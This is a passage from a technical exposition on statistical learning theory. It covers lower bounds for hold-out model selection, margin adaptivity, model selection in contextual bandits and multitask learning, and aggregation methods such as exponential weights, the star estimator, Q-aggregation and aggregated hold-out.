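For a longer list of candidates, let m inputs be equally likely, and let each input's label be decided by its own coin, which has bias g in an unknown direction. The candidates are the K = 2^m possible labelings of these inputs. One of them gives the more likely label at every input, so it is the best possible predictor.

Each input gets about n/m examples, and examples of one input reveal nothing about the coins of the others. The learner therefore faces m separate coin problems with n/m examples each. Setting g = 0.38 √(m/n) makes the expected cost at least

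0.17 √(m/n) = 0.17 √(log₂ K / n),

averaged over all settings of the coins, so at least one setting is that bad. The table compares this with the upper bound √(ln K / (2n)) for n = 2,000.

| Candidates K | Every rule pays at least | Hold-out pays at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0038 | 0.013 |
| 1,024 | 0.012 | 0.042 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.017 | 0.059 |

The two columns differ by a factor of 3.5 for every K. In the worst case, no other way of comparing candidates can reduce the excess risk added by hold-out selection by more than this factor.

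The bound applies to every learner, including those that don't have to pick from the list. Under 0-1 loss, any predictor must label each input positive or negative, and a wrong label adds 2g to the excess risk on that input, wherever the predictor came from. Lecué proves the bound with essentially this construction in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*.

### Losses for which only selectors are stuck

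If the labels are coded as 0 and 1 and the loss is squared error, the constant predictors 0 and 1 have the same losses as before, so a selector still has an excess risk of 0.17/√n on one of the two coins. But a learner that isn't limited to these two predictors can predict 1/2, which has a risk of 1/4, while both candidates have a risk of nearly 1/2.

Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, prove the lower bound of order √(ln K / n) for selectors under squared loss. In their problem, each example gives every candidate a normally distributed score with standard deviation σ. One candidate has a mean score of (σ/2) √(ln K / n), and the others have mean zero. A candidate's risk is 1/2 minus its mean score, so a wrong pick has an excess risk of exactly (σ/2) √(ln K / n).

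The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly, on average, a sample favours the true explanation over another. Between any two choices of the special candidate, it is

n × 2 × (σ²/4)(ln K / n) / (2σ²) = (ln K)/4.

Reliably identifying one of K possibilities requires a divergence of about ln K, so every selector fails with at least some constant probability. On the same problem, a suitable weighted average of the candidates has excess risk of only order (ln K)/n.

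*Interplay between concentration, complexity and geometry in learning theory* describes a case where selection is hard under squared error. The function to be learned lies about equally far from many candidates, and a shift of order √(ln K / n) towards one of them makes that one the best. *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) extends the bound to density estimation with integrated squared error. It also shows that the dependence on the confidence level is unavoidable. For suitable candidates and any x that is not too large, for every selector there is a distribution under which its excess risk is at least of order √((x + ln K)/n) with probability at least e^(−x)/24.

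Lecué's paper on classification shows that the change between the two kinds of loss comes at the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), with labels y of ±1 and predictions between −1 and 1. It studies a family of losses that runs from 0-1 loss through the hinge loss to losses that curve upwards. Up to and including the hinge loss, no learner can guarantee an excess risk below order √(ln K / n). For every loss beyond it, the best guarantee is of order (ln K)/n, and selectors cannot achieve it. The hinge loss is a straight line over the range of the predictions, so the loss of an average of predictions equals the average of their losses, and averaging gains nothing. With a curved loss, the average prediction has a lower loss than the average of the individual losses.

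Low noise does not always help selectors either. Suppose every label is positive, so there is no noise, and 20 candidates label inputs by independent coin flips. One candidate is right with probability 0.518 and the others with probability 0.5. By symmetry, the selector most likely to find the best candidate is again the one that picks the lowest validation error. With 2,000 examples, it succeeds only about 42% of the time, and its error exceeds the best candidate's by 0.010 on average. A learner that is not restricted to the 20 candidates will output "always positive" and make no errors.

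This is consistent with the rates of order 1/n that hold-out achieves under a Bernstein condition, because those bounds multiply the best candidate's excess risk by a constant above 1, and here that excess risk is nearly 1/2. Under a margin condition with exponent β, Lecué's paper proves that the worst-case gap between any selector's risk and the best candidate's is at least of order (ln K / n)^(1/(2−β)), and it leaves open whether any selector attains this rate. The noise-free example shows that none does, since it satisfies the condition for every β and still forces a gap of order √(ln K / n).

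### When each class has its own margin condition

The fast rates for hold-out assume one noise condition that covers all the candidates. Arlot and Bartlett (2011), in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning*, ask for more. In their setting each class H_k has its own margin constant ρ_k, such that every h in H_k satisfies

excess risk of h ≥ ρ_k × variance of the loss difference between h and the best possible predictor.

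If H_k contained the best possible predictor, Massart and Nédélec's bound would limit the excess risk of ERM in that class to order

min { d_k ln n / (n ρ_k), √(d_k / n) }.

A rule has strong margin adaptivity if, without using the constants ρ_k, its excess risk over the best possible predictor is at most a constant times the smallest value, over all classes, of approximation error plus this rate.

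A strongly adaptive rule could improve greatly on an ordinary guarantee. Arlot and Bartlett construct a list of fixed classifiers in which the even-numbered ones satisfy the condition with ρ_k = 1, but the list as a whole satisfies it only with an exponent β below 1 because of the odd-numbered ones. On this list, a strongly adaptive rule would have excess risk of order ln n / n, while a guarantee based on the common condition gives only n^(−1/(2−β)), or n^(−2/3) for β = 1/2.

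For nested classes, strong adaptivity is possible. Arlot and Bartlett train in every class on the whole sample and add a penalty called a local Rademacher complexity, which they compute from the data. It measures how well the differences between the nearly best predictors in a class can match random signs attached to the examples. If each H_k has VC dimension d_k, then with probability at least 1 minus a constant times n^(−2), the excess risk of the chosen predictor is at most a constant times

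min { approximation error of H_k + (ln K + ln n + d_k ln(e n ρ_k / d_k)) / (n ρ_k) }.

Up to logarithms, this is the rate that the definition asks for.

This is hard to prove because a class whose losses vary a lot can look good by luck. If such a class contains the class with the best trade-off, it contains the best predictors of both classes. When the losses of these two predictors differ widely, the local complexity is large, which raises the penalty. If the lucky class is instead contained in the class with the best trade-off, all its predictors satisfy the larger class's margin condition, which limits the variance.

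Arlot and Bartlett concede that the theoretical constants in the penalty are certainly too large for practical use. The result also does not apply directly to hold-out, because hold-out compares single trained predictors, which are not nested even when their classes are.

### Two classes that defeat every selector

Without nesting, two classes with one predictor each are enough to make strong adaptivity impossible. The candidates are "always 1" and "always 0". There are two inputs, a rare one a with probability 1/(2n) and a common one b. Arlot and Bartlett define two distributions:

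- Under P₁, the label of a is always 0, and the label of b is 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2n).
- Under P₀, every label is the opposite of what it would be under P₁.

Under P₁ the best possible predictor answers 0 on a and 1 on b. "Always 1" differs from it only on a, where the label is certain, so its excess risk is 1/(2n) and its margin constant is slightly above 1. It is also the only predictor in its class, so no training is needed. A strongly adaptive rule should therefore have an excess risk of at most order ln n / n. "Always 0" differs from the best predictor only on b, where the label is nearly a fair coin flip, and its excess risk is about √(2/n). Under P₀ the two candidates swap roles.

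The input a is absent from the sample with probability about 0.61. When it is absent, the selector has only n flips of a coin whose bias is 0.71/√n, which is the problem from the start of this section. The majority rule errs on that problem with probability 0.079, so every selector picks the wrong candidate with probability at least about 0.05 on one of the two distributions.

Arlot and Bartlett prove this by counting. Each number of ones within √n of n/2 has probability at least a constant times 1/√n under both distributions. For each such number, the selector picks one of the two candidates with probability at least 1/2. This is the same candidate under P₀ and P₁, because once a is absent and the number of ones is known, every order of the labels is equally likely. One candidate is therefore favoured for at least half of these roughly 2√n numbers, and the selector errs with constant probability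 under the distribution that makes this candidate wrong. The probability of picking a candidate can include the selector's own randomness, so the proof also covers randomized selectors.

For n = 10,000, the wrong pick has an excess risk of 0.014, while Arlot and Bartlett's target for a strongly adaptive rule is 0.0015. The ratio between the two grows like √n / ln n. The selector achieves only a rate of 1/√n, although one of its two candidates has an excess risk of order 1/n. No penalty can fix this, because the sample does not show which candidate has the favourable margin.

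Nesting the classes would help only a learner who already knew how to order them. Under P₁ it should start with the class containing "always 1" and add the other predictor in a second, larger class. Under P₀ it should do the reverse. If it chooses the order from the data or at random, it gets the order wrong with at least constant probability. Two unrelated learning methods have no natural order, unlike polynomials, which can be ordered by degree.

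The obstacle disappears when all classes share the same margin condition. It also does not worsen the rate when even the best trade-off falls no faster than 1/√n.

### When the learner has to pay for its data

In contextual bandits, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes, not knowing the right class can increase regret by much more than a logarithmic factor. For a single class of N policies, a standard algorithm, Exp4, has regret of order √(T ln N) over T rounds, ignoring the dependence on the number of actions. With nested classes, the goal is to achieve this regret with N equal to the size of the smallest class that contains the best policy.

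Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, show that it cannot have it. If its regret against a small class is at most of order C√T, its regret against a larger class of N policies can be as high as order

max { C, (ln N)/C } × √T.

The paper also gives an algorithm that achieves this trade-off for any chosen C, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of classes. Suppose the small class contains one policy, ln N = 100 and T = 1,000,000. With constants set to 1, a learner that knew it needed the large class would have regret 10,000. A learner that keeps its regret against the small class at 1,000 may have regret as high as 100,000 against the large one. To lower that to 10,000, it must let its regret against the small class rise to 10,000 too.

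The lower bound uses three actions. The single policy in the small class always takes the third, which has a constant loss of 1/2 − Δ/4. The other policies choose between the first two actions according to random bits in the context, so their choices look like independent coin flips. The losses of these two actions sum to 1. Either all these policies have expected loss 1/2, or one of them has expected loss 1/2 − Δ/2 and is the best policy overall.

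Taking one of the first two actions reveals every policy's loss in that round, but adds Δ/4 to the regret if no policy is good. The third action reveals nothing. Marinov and Zimmert prove that detecting whether a good policy exists takes as many revealing rounds as identifying it, on the order of (ln N)/Δ². This is because, as with a long list of candidates, some of N useless policies will look good by luck.

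A learner with regret of at most C√T against the small class can play only about 4C√T/Δ revealing rounds. If Δ is a small enough multiple of (ln N)/(C√T), these are too few to find the good policy, and the learner loses Δ/4 in most rounds, for a total of order (ln N/C)√T.

This trade-off applies to algorithms that, like Exp4, choose a policy before looking at the context. For algorithms without this restriction, Marinov and Zimmert prove a weaker result that still answers an open question. For any fixed α with 1/2 ≤ α < 1, no algorithm can guarantee regret of order (ln N)^(1−α) T^α for every class in a nested sequence at once, even up to logarithmic factors.

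Linear classes have the same problem. *Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits* (Zhu and Nowak, 2021) shows that without further assumptions no learner can achieve regret of order √(dT) when the right dimension d is unknown. Zhu finds that not knowing d makes the task only modestly harder when the learner just has to name the best action at the end, since trying bad actions along the way then adds no regret.

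Hold-out avoids this difficulty because the learner can compute every candidate's loss on each validation example without penalty, whichever candidate it then chooses.

### When the examples come from different tasks

In multitask learning, the learner has data sets from many related tasks and must choose which to rely on to predict well on one target task. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) studies this choice when all the tasks share the same best classifier, an assumption that should make the choice easier.

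The first example has N data sets of n labels each. In one data set, each label is correct with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/n). In the others, the labels are fair coin flips. A learner who knows which data set is informative can take its majority label and err with probability at most δ. A learner who does not know errs with probability at least 0.146 once N ≥ δ^(−8).

For δ = 0.01, this requires 10^16 data sets. Among that many fair data sets, the most lopsided deviate from 1/2 by about 2ε in both directions, so the informative one does not stand out. Increasing n does not help, because ε and these chance deviations both shrink like 1/√n.

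Hanneke and Xu point out that the example alone is inconclusive, because the best worst-case rate for a learner who knows how the tasks relate is also of order ε here, so the uninformed learner's rate is no worse. Their main theorem resolves this, assuming that every task satisfies a Bernstein condition with the same exponent β strictly between 0 and 1. Only one rare input has an uncertain label. In the useful tasks, including the target, this input is more common and its label is less noisy than in the other tasks.

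A learner who knows which t data sets are useful can pool them and achieve an excess risk of at most order (nt)^(−1/(2−β)). Without this knowledge, every learner has an excess risk of at least order

(n√N)^(−1/(2−β))

on some problem of this kind, even though t is much larger than √N. Simply pooling all N data sets comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

Pooling does not always work so well, however. In the coin example, if the bias ε stays constant as n grows, the fair data sets obscure the informative one once N is of order n. Hanneke and Xu give a method that keeps only the classifiers whose error is close to the lowest on every data set, and its excess risk in this example is of order 1/n.

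The theorem holds for every n, while an earlier one by Hanneke and Kpotufe required n < 2/β − 1, which means fewer than three examples per task when β = 1/2. But the number of tasks must be at least n^(nβ/(1−β)). With β = 1/2 and n = 10, that is 10 billion tasks, of which about 4.6 million are useful, and the uninformed learner's excess risk is about 13 times the informed learner's, ignoring constants. With n = 20, the theorem requires 10^26 tasks. The theorem therefore shows that more data per task does not solve the problem if the number of tasks can also grow. Whether a learner can adapt with far fewer tasks is an open question.

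The proof that hold-out works assumes that all examples come from the distribution on which the learner will be judged. In the multitask problem, most examples do not, and the learner cannot tell which ones do. Adding a validation set of n examples from the target task would not change the result, because it would only be one more useful data set, far too small to show which of the others to pool.

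## Averaging the candidates in place of picking one

Under squared error, no rule that picks one candidate can guarantee an excess risk over the best candidate below order √(ln K / n_v). A learner that averages the candidates' predictions can reduce this to order (ln K)/n_v. It still trains the candidates on the training part, but uses the validation part to choose weights for the average instead of a single candidate.

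### Why an average can beat its members

Give each candidate h_k a weight p_k ≥ 0, with the weights summing to 1, and let h_p be the weighted average of the predictions. For any input x and label y,

Σ p_k (h_k(x) − y)² = (h_p(x) − y)² + Σ p_k (h_k(x) − h_p(x))².

There is no cross term, because the deviations from h_p(x) average to zero. Taking the expectation over a fresh example gives

R(h_p) = Σ p_k R(h_k) − V(p),

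where V(p) is the variance of the candidates' predictions under the weights, averaged over inputs. The sum on the right is the expected risk of a learner that picks one candidate at random with these probabilities. Averaging lowers that risk by V(p). Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, note that an inequality of the same form holds for any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

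If the coin in the earlier example is fair, the constants 0 and 1 each have risk 1/2. With equal weights, the variance of their predictions is 1/4, so their average has risk 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

Averaging can also do harm, because it gives weight to worse candidates. Take two candidates whose risks differ by r and whose predictions have mean squared difference D. The risk of their equal average, minus that of the better candidate, is

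r/2 − D/4.

The average is at least as good as the better candidate when D ≥ 2r. If D < 2r, the learner should pick one, and the choice is then easy. For predictions and labels between 0 and 1, the losses on an example differ by at most twice the difference between the predictions, so the difference between the two validation errors has a standard deviation of at most 2√(D/n_v). Hold-out is likely to pick the wrong candidate only if r is at most about this standard deviation, which together with D < 2r implies r ≤ 8/n_v. So a learner that averages when the predictions differ a lot and picks when they are similar should lose only order 1/n_v.

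For a list of K candidates, the lowest excess risk over the best candidate that any learner can guarantee with probability 1 − δ is of order

ln(K/δ) / n_v.

With n_v = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and constants set to 1, this is 0.003 for 20 candidates and 0.008 for a million. For selectors, the order is √(ln K / n_v), which gives 0.039 and 0.083.

### Why not minimize over all averages?

An obvious method, choosing the weights whose average has the lowest validation error, fits the noise when the list of candidates is long. Dai, Rigollet and Zhang (2012), in *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation*, give an example with fixed inputs, a true function of 0 and normal noise. With 10,000 inputs and noise of variance 1, suppose one candidate predicts 0 everywhere and is therefore perfect, while each of 112 others predicts 100 or −100 at one of 56 inputs and 0 elsewhere. Small weights on these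 spikes can reproduce the noise at all 56 inputs exactly, so the chosen average has an excess risk of about 56/10,000 = 0.0056. That is about 12 times (ln K)/n, and in general the excess risk falls only like 1/√n if the number of spikes grows like √n.

Lecué and Rigollet (2014), in *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation*, describe the problem as a compromise between geometry and complexity. The list of candidates is small but contains no averages, while the set of all averages is too complex. The methods below restrict the averages or penalize them.

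### Exponential weights

The learner computes the validation error of each candidate and sets

p_k proportional to exp(−n_v R_v(h_k) / T).

The number T > 0 is called the temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the weight goes to the hold-out winner, and at a high one the weights are nearly equal. These weights minimize

Σ p_k R_v(h_k) + (T/n_v) Σ p_k ln(K p_k),

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights.

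For a long time, theory supported only a modified version, the progressive mixture. It computes exponential weights from the first i validation examples, for every i from 0 to n_v, and averages the resulting n_v + 1 predictors. For predictions and labels between 0 and 1 and T = 8, its expected excess risk over the best candidate is at most 8 ln K / (n_v + 1). Lecué and Mendelson asked in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures* (2013) whether the extra averaging was necessary. It is not. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, prove that for every T ≥ 4 plain exponential weights satisfy

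E R(h_p) ≤ min R(h_k) + T ln K / (n_v + 1).

With T = 4, K = 20 and n_v = 2,000, the last term is 0.006. The Hoeffding bound for hold-out, √(ln K / (2n_v)), is 0.027.

The proof adds one fresh example to the validation part, for a total of n_v + 1.

1. The examples are interchangeable, so the expected risk of h_p equals the expected average of n_v + 1 leave-one-out losses, in which the learner computes the weights without one example and predicts that example.
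2. Leaving out an example multiplies the weight of h_k by exp(loss of h_k on that example / T), before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. This shifts weight towards the candidates that do badly on the example.
3. For T ≥ 4 the shift is small enough that the variance of the predictions makes up for it. The loss of the shifted average is at most Σ p_k × (loss of h_k), with the weights p_k from all n_v + 1 examples.
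4. Summing over the examples gives Σ p_k S_k, where S_k is the total loss of h_k. Exponential weights keep this sum below min S_k + T ln K. Dividing by n_v + 1 and taking expectations completes the proof.

Step 3 is the new part. For the constants 0 and 1 with equal weights and T = 4, leaving out an example with label 1 raises the weight of the constant 0 from 0.50 to 0.56. This raises the loss of the average on that example from 0.25 to 0.32, still below the mean individual loss of 0.50.

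The temperature T must stay constant as the sample grows. Høgsgaard and colleagues also construct lists of candidates on which the excess risk is at least of order T ln(K − 1)/n_v, so a growing T gives a worse rate. Below some constant temperature, exponential weights behave too much like a rule that picks a single candidate.

### Good on average, bad on many samples

The bound for exponential weights holds only in expectation. Dai and colleagues show that for long enough lists of candidates and any temperature, the method's excess risk over the best candidate is at least σ²/(4√n) with probability at least 0.06, where σ² is the noise variance.

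An example with two candidates shows how both results can be true. Again let the true function be 0 at 10,000 fixed inputs, with noise of variance 1. One candidate predicts 100 at the first input and 0 elsewhere. The other predicts 101 at the second input and 0 elsewhere. Their excess risks over the true function are 1 and 1.020, and the excess risk of their equal-weight average is 0.505. The total squared errors of the two candidates on the sample differ by an amount with standard deviation 284. With T = 4, exponential weighting therefore almost always puts nearly all the weight on one candidate.

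On about 24% of samples, the average puts most of its weight on the worse candidate, and its risk is 0.020 higher than the better candidate's. On about 2% of samples, the two held-out errors are so close that each candidate gets at least a tenth of the weight, and the average's risk is then 0.16 to 0.50 lower than the better candidate's. These rare gains outweigh the more frequent losses, so the expected excess risk over the better candidate is about −0.004. A learner with only one sample will usually not see such a gain.

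### The star estimator

Jean-Yves Audibert's star estimator was the first method to achieve the order ln(K/δ)/n_v with high probability as well as in expectation. It has two steps:

1. Find the hold-out winner h_win.
2. Among all averages of h_win with one other candidate, choose the one with the lowest validation error.

It minimizes R_v(λh_k + (1 − λ)h_win) over all k and all λ between 0 and 1. The name comes from the shape of this set, a group of line segments joining the winner to each of the other candidates. Because the set has only K − 1 segments, it leaves much less room to fit noise than the set of all averages.

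For a given h_k, let the gap be R_v(h_k) − R_v(h_win), and let D_v be the mean squared difference between the two candidates' predictions on the validation inputs. By the variance identity, the best λ is

λ = (1/2)(1 − gap/D_v),

or 0 if this is negative. The learner mixes in another candidate only if that candidate's predictions differ enough to make up for its higher error. In the example with predictions of 100 and 101, D_v is 2.02 and the gap is usually a few hundredths, so the star estimator gives each candidate about half the weight and has an excess risk of about 0.51 over the true function, whichever candidate wins. It requires neither a temperature nor a value of δ.

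### Q-aggregation

Q-aggregation considers all averages but gives them less credit for disagreement. With equal prior weights, it minimizes

(1/2) R_v(h_p) + (1/2) Σ p_k R_v(h_k)

over the weights. If V_v(p) is the variance of the predictions averaged over the validation inputs, the variance identity turns this into

Σ p_k R_v(h_k) − (1/2) V_v(p).

Q-aggregation uses half of the variance term. Without that term, the minimum would put all the weight on the hold-out winner. If the learner used the full term, it would minimize the validation error over all averages of the candidates and could fit the noise.

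The learner can also give the candidates prior weights w_k, as in the hold-out method for infinite lists, by adding (b/n_v) Σ p_k ln(1/w_k) to the objective for a large enough constant b. Lecué and Rigollet prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h_p) ≤ min { R(h_k) + (b/n_v) ln(1/w_k) } + (2b/n_v) ln(1/δ),

and that the same bound without the last term holds in expectation. The theorem covers any Lipschitz, strongly convex loss when labels and predictions are bounded. With equal prior weights, the added term is the same for every p, so the learner can omit it and does not need to know b.

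The objective is convex, and Dai and colleagues give greedy algorithms that minimize it by adding one candidate at a time. With equal prior weights, stopping after two steps gives the star estimator.

The proved constants are much larger than those for exponential weights. For squared error with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, the theorem requires b > 80. With K = 20, the bound in expectation is then smaller than the Hoeffding bound for hold-out only when n_v exceeds about 38,000. For exponential weights with T = 4, about 100 examples are enough for the bound to be smaller than Hoeffding's.

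### When the problem stays the same as the sample grows

These guarantees cover the worst case, where the distribution may be different for every sample size. On a fixed distribution with a fixed finite list, hold-out eventually stops making mistakes. Let Δ be the smallest positive excess risk of any candidate over the best one. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the loss differences, gives

P( hold-out picks a candidate that is not the best ) ≤ K exp(−Δ² n_v / 8).

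For K = 20, Δ = 0.1 and n_v = 10,000, this is less than 0.0001. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard and colleagues ask whether a method with the optimal worst-case excess risk can also reach zero excess risk this reliably.

Most of the methods they compare cannot:

- Exponential weights give every candidate some weight, so on some problems the excess risk is always positive, though it falls exponentially.
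- The progressive mixture always includes the predictor based on no examples, with weight 1/(n_v + 1). On some problems its expected excess risk is at least 1/(8(n_v + 1)²).
- The star estimator has an expected excess risk of exactly 1/(8n_v) on a simple problem with two candidates.

In the problem where the star estimator fails, the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the label is an independent fair coin flip. One candidate always predicts 1/2, which is optimal, and the other predicts the input. An average with weight λ on the worse candidate has excess risk λ²/4, which rises so slowly near λ = 0 that even a slight chance agreement between inputs and labels in the sample favours a positive λ. Let S be the average of n_v random signs, each +1 when the label equals the input and −1 otherwise. The star estimator sets λ = S whenever S is positive, which happens on almost half of all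 samples.

With only half the variance term, the objective of Q-aggregation rises at a definite slope as λ leaves 0. It equals

1/4 + λ(1/8 − S/2) + λ²/8,

so the worse candidate gets weight only if S exceeds 1/4. By Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−n_v/32), or 0.002 for n_v = 200.

Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation with equal prior weights behaves this way on every fixed finite list. The excess risk is positive with probability at most C exp(−cn_v), where C and c depend on the problem. If some average has a lower expected objective than the best candidate's risk, the learner ends up with an average that has lower risk than the best candidate. Otherwise, moving away from the best candidate is either harmless or raises the objective at a positive slope, and the weights that would raise it become exactly zero.

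| Method | Cost of order ln K / n_v in expectation | Cost of order ln(K/δ) / n_v with probability 1 − δ | Zero excess risk on fixed problems, except with exponentially small probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | no | no | yes |
| Exponential weights, constant T ≥ 4 | yes | no | no |
| Star estimator | yes | yes | no |
| Q-aggregation, equal prior weights | yes | yes | yes |

Other methods discard every candidate whose error exceeds the winner's by more than a threshold and then average the rest. Some of these reliably reach zero excess risk, but they have the optimal cost only at a confidence level δ that the learner sets in advance, rather than at every level at once. Of all the estimators compared, only Q-aggregation fully meets both standards.

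### A trade-off for infinite lists

For some infinite lists, one algorithm has the optimal worst-case cost and another reaches zero excess risk exponentially fast on every fixed problem, but no algorithm does both. Høgsgaard and colleagues express the trade-off through a function φ(n) with values of at least 4, which can be chosen freely. For every algorithm and every φ, at least one of two statements holds along some sequence of growing sample sizes n:

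- On one fixed distribution, P( excess risk > 0 ) ≥ (1/4) exp(−c n/φ(n)).
- On distributions that may change with n, P( excess risk ≥ c′/φ(n) ) ≥ 9/20.

The constants c and c′ depend on the list. If an algorithm's worst-case excess risk is of order 1/√n, for example, its failure probability on fixed problems can at best be of order exp(−c√n). If its worst-case excess risk is of the optimal order 1/n, its failure probability on some fixed problem need not shrink as n grows.

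The example has one candidate that always predicts 1/2 and, for every whole number i, a candidate that predicts 1 at input i and 1/2 elsewhere. Suppose labels are fair coin flips and large inputs are increasingly rare. Sometimes the largest input in the sample, say 4, appears a few times and always with label 1. A learner whose probability of failure on this distribution is exponentially small must ignore such runs. But under another distribution, 4 is the largest possible input and its label is always 1. Samples like this one are then common, so a learner that ignores them often predicts worse than the best candidate.

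Q-aggregation also achieves the best available compromise, up to constants. The learner runs both algorithms on half the sample, then combines the two results using Q-aggregation on the other half. The prior weights and the constant b determine which guarantee the combination favours.

These results about fixed problems do not directly apply to ordinary hold-out, even with a finite list of classes. The theorems keep the candidates the same as n grows, but in ordinary hold-out the training part grows too and produces new candidates. The gap Δ between them may shrink, and if it shrinks like 1/√n, the bound K exp(−Δ² n_v / 8) never becomes small. In the earlier regression problem with the constant 0 and a fitted constant, hold-out with a fifth of the sample picked the wrong class 42% of the time at every sample size. The worst-case guarantees still apply because they hold for any list of candidates,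 including those the training part produces.

### Aggregated hold-out

Exponential weights, the star estimator and Q-aggregation combine different candidates from one split. A learner can instead use several splits and average their winners. Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle (2021), in *Aggregated Hold-Out*, give the first theoretical guarantees for this method, which practitioners were already using:

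1. Choose V splits of the sample, all with n_t training examples, without looking at the data.
2. On each split, train in every class and keep the predictor with the lowest validation error.
3. Output the average of the V winners.

Aggregated hold-out selects a predictor on each split and then averages the selected predictors, whereas V-fold cross-validation averages each class's errors across the splits and then selects one class. Training takes about as long for both. Aggregated hold-out does not retrain the selected predictors, so each one was chosen by its error on examples it was not trained on.

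If the loss is convex in the prediction, the risk of an average is at most the average of the risks:

R( (1/V) Σ f_v ) ≤ (1/V) Σ R(f_v),

where f_v is the winner on split v. All the splits have the same sizes, so each f_v has the same expected risk as an ordinary hold-out winner. Aggregated hold-out is therefore at least as good as hold-out in expectation, and every bound on hold-out's expected risk also applies to it. Under squared error, the variance identity gives the exact improvement, which is the average variance of the V winners' predictions. The method helps most when different splits produce different predictors.

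The argument does not apply to averaging the chosen hyperparameters, because the risk may not be convex in them. Some hyperparameters, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour rule, are whole numbers that the learner cannot sensibly average.

### What voting costs in classification

With 0-1 loss, the natural counterpart of averaging is a majority vote, but the vote can have a higher risk than any of the classifiers in it. Suppose three separate regions each contain 1% of inputs, and each of three classifiers is wrong throughout a different pair of regions and right everywhere else. Each classifier has a risk of 2%. Two of the three are wrong in every region, so the vote has a risk of 3%.

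With two labels, the vote's excess risk over the best possible predictor is at most twice the average excess risk of the voters, because wherever the vote disagrees with that predictor, at least half of the voters do too. Maillard and colleagues combine an inequality of this kind with a hold-out bound under a margin condition. They show that the vote's expected excess risk is at most 3 times that of the best candidate, plus a remainder that falls at the usual rate for that condition. In their proof, the 3 can be lowered to any constant above 2, but not to 2 itself, and lowering it makes the remainder larger.

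### Experiments with aggregated hold-out

Maillard and colleagues tested the method on simulated regression problems with 500 examples and absolute-error loss, where the learner had to choose the strength of a penalty. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared the results with an oracle that always chose the best penalty for the full sample. The table shows how far the average risk exceeded the oracle's, in thousandths, when each split used 80% of the data for training and the learner combined five results.

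| Method | Smooth function, one input | Discontinuous function, two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated hold-out, five folds | 1.95 | 0.32 |
| Averaging the chosen penalties, two variants | 1.66 and 1.51 | 2.10 and 1.97 |
| Bagged cross-validation | 5.46 | 6.97 |

For the smooth function, aggregated hold-out was slightly worse than averaging the penalties, and with ten random splits it matched cross-validation. On the harder problem, it was clearly the best method. With ten random splits, its risk there was indistinguishable from the oracle's, and on individual samples its risk was often lower than the oracle's, which is impossible for a method that picks a single candidate.

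They also chose the number of neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier. With ten or more splits, the vote did better than cross-validation, but with two it did worse. The oracle's excess risk was less than a quarter of that of either method. Bagged cross-validation, which runs cross-validation on samples drawn with replacement, did far worse. Copies of one example can end up in both the training and the validation part, and the method then often chose a single neighbour, as in the earlier example of leaked validation data.

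Most of the gain came from the first five splits. The paper suggests using at least ten splits, with 80% of the data for training. The theory guarantees only that the method does no worse than hold-out in expectation, and it does not explain why the method sometimes beats cross-validation.

The learner also needs to know how good the average is, which the winners' validation errors do not measure. *Cross-tested Aggregated Hold-out* (Rynkiewicz, ESANN, April 2026) adds an outer loop. The learner sets aside one fifth of the sample, runs the whole method on the rest, tests the average on the held-out fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. Rynkiewicz tried this on about 3,500 retinal photographs, using a neural network to predict the severity of an eye disease on a scale from 0 to 4. About 32,000 other photographs gave a close approximation to the true mean squared error.

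| Image width in pixels | Mean validation error of the winners | Cross-tested estimate | Error on the other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.486 | 0.455 | 0.449 |
| 512 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.307 |
| 1,024 | 0.260 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

The winners' validation errors overestimated the averaged predictor's error in one case and underestimated it in another, probably because of two opposing effects. Averaging makes the final predictor better than its members, so their validation errors tend to be too high. But each winner was the stage of training, out of 100, with the lowest error on its validation part, and this selection makes that error too low. The outer loop avoids both problems and leaves the predictor unchanged, but it requires 25 training runs instead of 5.

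### When to keep a single predictor

Under 0-1 loss, averaging has no advantage in the worst case, because the lower bound of order √(ln K / n_v) applies to every learner. A vote among the classifiers selected on several splits may still help if different splits select different classifiers. If the classifiers output probabilities and the goal is to minimize the squared error of those probabilities, the learner can average them, and the theoretical results for squared error apply.

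Even under squared error, averaging gains little when some candidate is close to the best possible predictor. If the best candidate has excess risk r over that predictor, hold-out selection adds at most order √(r ln K / n_v) + (ln K)/n_v. For K = 20, n_v = 2,000 and constants set to 1, the first term is 0.012 when r = 0.1 but only 0.0012 when r = 0.001. The second term is 0.0015 for both values of r, and every method adds at least that order of excess risk in the worst case.

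An average can also be slow to use. Exponential weights require predictions from all K candidates for each new input, aggregated hold-out requires up to V, and the star estimator requires at most two. If the predictors are linear in a common set of features, the learner can avoid this extra work by averaging their coefficients once and storing a single predictor. This generally doesn't work for nearest-neighbour rules or neural networks.

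Finally, an average is harder to interpret than a single candidate. A doctor can follow one small decision tree from the patient's measurements to the prediction, but not the average of ten trees with different splits. If the goal is to decide which variables matter or which class to study further, the learner has to pick one candidate anyway.

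## Reporting the winner's error and reusing the validation part

After choosing a predictor, the learner usually has to report how often that predictor errs. The winner's validation error is already available, but on average it is lower than the winner's risk.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

The lowest of K validation errors is biased downwards for the same reason as the lowest validation error in a class: the search for it uses the same examples. With the training part treated as known,

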